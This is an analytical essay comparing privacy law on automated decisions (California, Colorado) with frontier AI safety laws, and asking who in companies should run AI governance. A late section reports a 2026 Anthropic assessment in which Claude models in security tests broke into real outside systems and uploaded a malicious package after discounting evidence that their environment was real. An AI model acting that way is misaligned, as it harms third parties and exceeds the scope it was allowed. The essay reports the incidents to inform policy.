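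The rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. If a recruiter understands the score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to decide differently, the employer does not have to give the designer these protections. This limit makes California's rules similar to the GDPR's right concerning decisions made by software alone. Employers also do not have to offer the opt-out if the software assesses only an applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. ZwillGen's *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026), a law firm's guide to these rules, warns that employers using this exception still have duties on notice, access and risk assessment.

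Colorado's 2024 act, written specifically for AI, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026, a law firm's blog). It also required risk management programs and annual impact assessments. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the new law drops the duty of care, the mandatory risk programs and the annual assessments.

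The legislature kept the requirements for notice, explanation, correction and human review. If the Colorado employer rejects the designer, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can correct a wrong employment date, but not the score. She can also ask for a review by someone with the authority to overturn the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers any score that materially influences the decision, so, unlike in California, the software is still covered when a conscientious recruiter is involved.

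| Privacy tool | California's rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Detailed, including how to opt out | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | No |
| Explanation | On request | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with more on request |
| Correction | Through the general privacy law | Facts, but not scores or predictions |
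| Human appeal | As an alternative to the opt-out | Where commercially reasonable |
| Risk assessment | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general |

California is the best American example of AI governance as an extension of privacy governance. Its privacy agency used a privacy statute to regulate automated decisions, with nearly all of privacy law's usual tools. The law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein says that 23 states now have broad consumer privacy laws and that disclosures about automated decisions are becoming a standard feature of such laws. The firm advises companies to consider privacy and AI together, though it has a privacy practice and may benefit from that advice.

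Colorado's record is more mixed. Unlike the 2024 act, the new act covers only technology that processes personal data, and it takes its definition of personal data from the state's privacy law. That brings it closer to privacy law, but it also makes a violation a deceptive trade practice and leaves claims of discrimination to existing civil rights law. A lender whose notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already contains the required information need not send another. Colorado therefore draws on consumer protection, civil rights and credit law as well as privacy law, a mix much like the list in Fazlioglu's 2023 review. This supports her forecast about existing law better than the narrower idea that AI governance grows out of privacy governance.

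Colorado also kept the rights that individuals have to use themselves and dropped the assessments that companies would have had to carry out whether or not anyone used those rights. Solove would advise against that choice, given his critique. If the software marks down everyone with a career gap, each rejected applicant can ask for a review, but the act no longer requires the employer to look for the pattern. Developers must still tell employers what the software is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it is known to fail, and both must keep records for three years.

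How much this helps applicants will depend on enforcement, which looks likely to be light at first. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties they impose. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Until 2030, the office must also give most offenders 60 days to fix any violation it considers fixable before taking them to court. Applicants cannot sue under the act themselves. For the first year, the legislature gave the office $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

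## What privacy staff can govern, and what frontier safety laws add

Most of these laws let each organisation decide which staff write the notices, carry out the assessments and answer the regulator, and many organisations have chosen their privacy staff. The announcement of the July 2024 web conference by Hullen and colleagues, where Fazlioglu was a panellist, named five parts of a privacy program that can help with the AI Act: AI literacy, decision-making, documentation, subject rights, and technical and organisational measures.

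Some of the five parts are more useful than others. A privacy office that answers requests for personal data already has the forms, deadlines and identity checks it needs to handle requests to explain a decision. Its records and staff training are nearly as useful. Under decision-making, its main asset is probably a procedure that requires product teams to submit their plans and gives someone the authority to reject them.

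"Technical and organisational measures", the GDPR's phrase for security and similar safeguards, look like the weakest of the five. Amy Worley, a consultant qualified in both security and privacy, told Solove (2026) in *How AI Relates to Privacy* that many privacy people simply write in a DPIA that the measures are adequate and move on. If the bank's privacy office did that for its loan-scoring model, nobody would have asked whether an attacker could tamper with it.

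### Who runs AI governance in companies

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Privacy tied with legal and compliance as the function most often given primary responsibility for AI governance, but each had that role in only 22% of organisations. IT followed with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6% and security with 5%.

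Even 22% may be too high for companies in general. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, concedes that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The same article puts the share of companies that give privacy primary responsibility at 67% rather than 22%. It most likely took that number from another finding in the IAPP report, that 67% of respondents at organisations where privacy ran AI governance were confident their organisation could comply with the AI Act.

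The two most common difficulties with AI governance in the survey, each cited by 49%, were poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and poor understanding of the compliance duties. The report's chart shows 31% citing a shortage of qualified AI professionals, although its summary puts the figure at 23.5%. Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the next year. The IAPP also expects growing demand for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which few privacy officers have been trained to do.

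These figures are decent evidence that companies give privacy staff the work. The evidence that privacy staff do it well is much weaker, and is mainly that 67% were confident, compared with 52% of all respondents. The IAPP inferred from this that privacy is probably one of the better departments to lead AI governance and that IT, at 36%, is a poor one.

The data are too weak to support that inference. The AI Act had not yet entered into force when respondents answered, so they were predicting their compliance, and many were presumably judging their own department. Confidence was even higher, at 74%, where ethics and compliance was in charge, but those organisations were unusually large, averaging 43,460 employees compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, and the IAPP links confidence to size. Finding out whether privacy staff govern AI well would require comparing results under different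 departments, such as how many faulty systems each one caught before launch.

The report's case studies are more informative about how the work gets done, though each company is describing itself. At IBM and the recruitment company Randstad, privacy staff started the work and soon needed technical help. IBM, where Hullen works, gave the job to its Chief Privacy Office, which extended its existing system for tracking privacy assessments and brought in technical specialists. IBM eventually renamed the department the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Randstad, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice the legal implications of machine learning, in 2018, and it then involved IT.

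### The case for and against privacy staff

The IAPP is a non-profit that calls itself policy-neutral, but it has a commercial interest in this question because it sells training and a certificate called the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Its 2025 report includes a recommendation from an executive who holds the AIGP and believes that it makes candidates stand out. In an earlier IAPP survey, 33% of respondents cited a lack of professional training and certification. In the spring 2024 survey, only 13% named this lack as an obstacle. The two questions may have differed, but the later figure doesn't suggest that a lack of certificates is companies' main obstacle. The profession hasn't settled whether the AIGP is "essential", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Evolving Notions of Privacy and Data Gov. Brief Sheet* (2025) lists this as a discussion question.

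Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, argues in the IAPP article on privacy teams as a "missing link" that privacy staff are suited to AI governance because most of it has little to do with algorithms. Someone must establish why a model exists, what data feeds it, how its output affects people and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Privacy staff have long asked such questions about software they could not have built, and they know how to get answers from engineers. Worley adds that European law in particular has made them unusually good at mapping how data moves through an organisation.

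Tanriverdi accepts that others may have to check fairness metrics or watch for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. This concession matters more than she allows, because a privacy officer who cannot check an engineer's test could accept a poor one if the engineer seems confident. Jenny Le of the consultancy EY told the IAPP's 2025 summit that compliance needs both legal and technical experts, according to CIO Dive (2025). She also said nearly all her clients have more AI than they think, or at least more than their privacy teams know about.

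Workload is another objection. In *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals already had duties beyond privacy. The professional association ISACA surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. The law firm CMS warns of burnout and conflicts of interest. A privacy officer who is also responsible for an AI system's accuracy is supposed to argue for collecting less data but may want more.

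The best answer to these objections is to divide the work. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk sorts it into what privacy staff should keep, learn, redirect and buy. They should keep their assessments and vendor checks. They need to learn, for example, what deletion means once a company has trained a model on someone's data, since removing the data's influence may require retraining the model. Bias tests should go to data scientists and adversarial testing to security staff, and a company may have to buy monitoring tools or outside audits.

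Her scheme fits the bank well. The privacy office can insist on a bias test and record the result, while the data scientists choose the method and run it. But Troester-Falk also recognizes that this often fails in practice because the team that should receive the technical work may be overloaded or may not exist, so the privacy office takes it on by default. That would explain some of the survey figures, but it wouldn't show that the privacy office was the right choice.

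### What the frontier laws require

The bank's system makes decisions about identifiable people, so a privacy office has a starting point. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, aim to prevent severe harm from what a model can do or tends to do, whether or not the harm involves personal data.

The main examples of frontier safety laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Zweifel-Keegan groups them with a similar Illinois law as one wave of legislation because they all regulate the model as an object that somebody can examine at set points in its development. The AI Act's rules have applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it closer to SB 53, is due to apply from January 2027.

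| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report when releasing a model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model |
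| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws differ from a DPIA first in **the harm they address**. A DPIA covers harm to the people whose data an organisation uses, such as the bank's applicants. SB 53 covers catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model might contribute to one by helping someone make a biological weapon. The victims may never have used the model, and its developer may hold no data about them.

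DPIAs and the frontier laws also have different triggers. Whether a DPIA is required depends on how an organisation plans to use personal data, so a clinic that runs patient files through a small model may need one. The frontier laws apply mainly on the basis of the computing power used in training. The clinic's model would fall far below the threshold, while a model above it would be covered even if its training data contained no personal data. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough measure of danger, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that critics have challenged these thresholds because a model's size doesn't reliably match its capability.

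A DPIA mostly requires knowledge of the law, the organisation and its data, with some help from engineers. A company needs people who understand biology, hacking and model testing to judge whether a model could help build a weapon or take over a computer network. Even specialists miss risks. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and obtained feasible plans for attacks that would harm national security and the economy.

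A company usually addresses a risk found in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by collecting less data, restricting who sees it, giving people a way to object or abandoning the project. A frontier developer might instead delay a release, train the model to refuse certain requests, limit access to trusted users or protect the model from theft. Individual rights are of little use here, because a person's right to correct their data doesn't extend to a model's ability to hack.

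### The 2026 break-ins

The incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are a good test of these differences. In four cases, Claude models taking part in security tests broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

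The law may not have required a DPIA for such a test, since a simulation would normally contain no real people's data. But a DPIA might well have caught the configuration error, because a careful assessor maps where data can travel and would have asked an engineer to confirm that the test network was closed.

The assessment would almost certainly not have revealed how the models would behave once they were connected. To learn that, researchers have to give a model conflicting clues about whether its situation is real and see whether it stops. A DPIA form has no obvious place for this question, and few privacy officers would know how to design the experiment. Privacy law could still have applied afterwards, since the owners of the outside systems might have had to report a data breach if those systems held personal data.

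The frontier laws are a closer fit, but they also have gaps. SB 53 mostly requires developers to report incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that involved no deception and hurt no one would probably not qualify. The harm also occurred during testing, when a law focused on a model's release offers less protection. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since recommended risk assessments during training and internal use as well as before release. California's expert advisers also want new rules on companies' use of AI to develop better AI. Both proposals move further from data protection law.

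### Fazlioglu on responsible AI

Fazlioglu ended her 2023 IAPP review of US policy by saying that AI "can be neither responsible nor irresponsible in and of itself", but that people and organisations can use or deploy it responsibly or irresponsibly.

This may be a point about moral responsibility, which would be compatible with safety testing. A dog cannot be guilty of biting the postman, so the blame falls on its owner, who therefore ought to know whether it bites. By the same logic, Anthropic is responsible for the break-ins and cannot shift the blame to Claude. A company that must answer for its models has good reason to test them.

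But the remark can also mean that harm comes only from how people use AI. Her examples in the same passage suggest this, since they are child predators who use AI to avoid detection and criminals who use it for financial scams. If so, she overlooks a model's own tendencies. Nobody in the 2026 tests wanted to attack a real company. The people running them made a mistake, and the models turned it into a break-in by disregarding the evidence. A policy that covered only responsible use might have fixed the network without changing the models.

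The first reading is probably closer to what she meant, since the remark ends a review of what lawmakers and regulators were doing. She also knew of proposals to regulate models themselves. In her IAPP article that year on the AI Act negotiations, she reported that the European Parliament wanted developers of foundation models, the broad class that includes ChatGPT's models, to involve independent experts and to test the models extensively for safety, predictability and "corrigibility". Corrigibility means, roughly, that people can correct or stop a system without it resisting. Fazlioglu described these duties as a likely point of contention and did not say whether she supported them.

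The contrast between her approach and the safety-focused one is inferred from her texts, not from a debate between her and safety researchers. She says little about dangerous capabilities, but this is weak evidence that she thinks them unimportant, because few of the practitioners she writes for work for frontier developers.

Her colleague Casovan addresses the divide more directly in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, where she distinguishes catastrophic risk, a major topic in the United States, from the nearer risks that the AI Act's high-risk rules cover. She reports a concern raised on her panel at an IAPP conference in Brussels that fear of catastrophe can overshadow problems with AI already in use. She also sees common ground, including a role for independent audits.

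Privacy laws and frontier safety laws also have much of their paperwork in common. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and penalises them for departing from it, much as the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. The RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline matches the GDPR's for data breaches. The IAPP research team's chart puts security and incident response in the overlap between privacy and AI governance, and both approaches rely on records of who approved what.

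An experienced privacy office could therefore be useful to a frontier developer. After the break-ins, it could have preserved the logs, found out who had approved the test network, contacted the owners of the affected systems and checked which regulators needed to be told. Researchers would still have had to work out why the models carried on, and whether a change in training had stopped them from doing it again.
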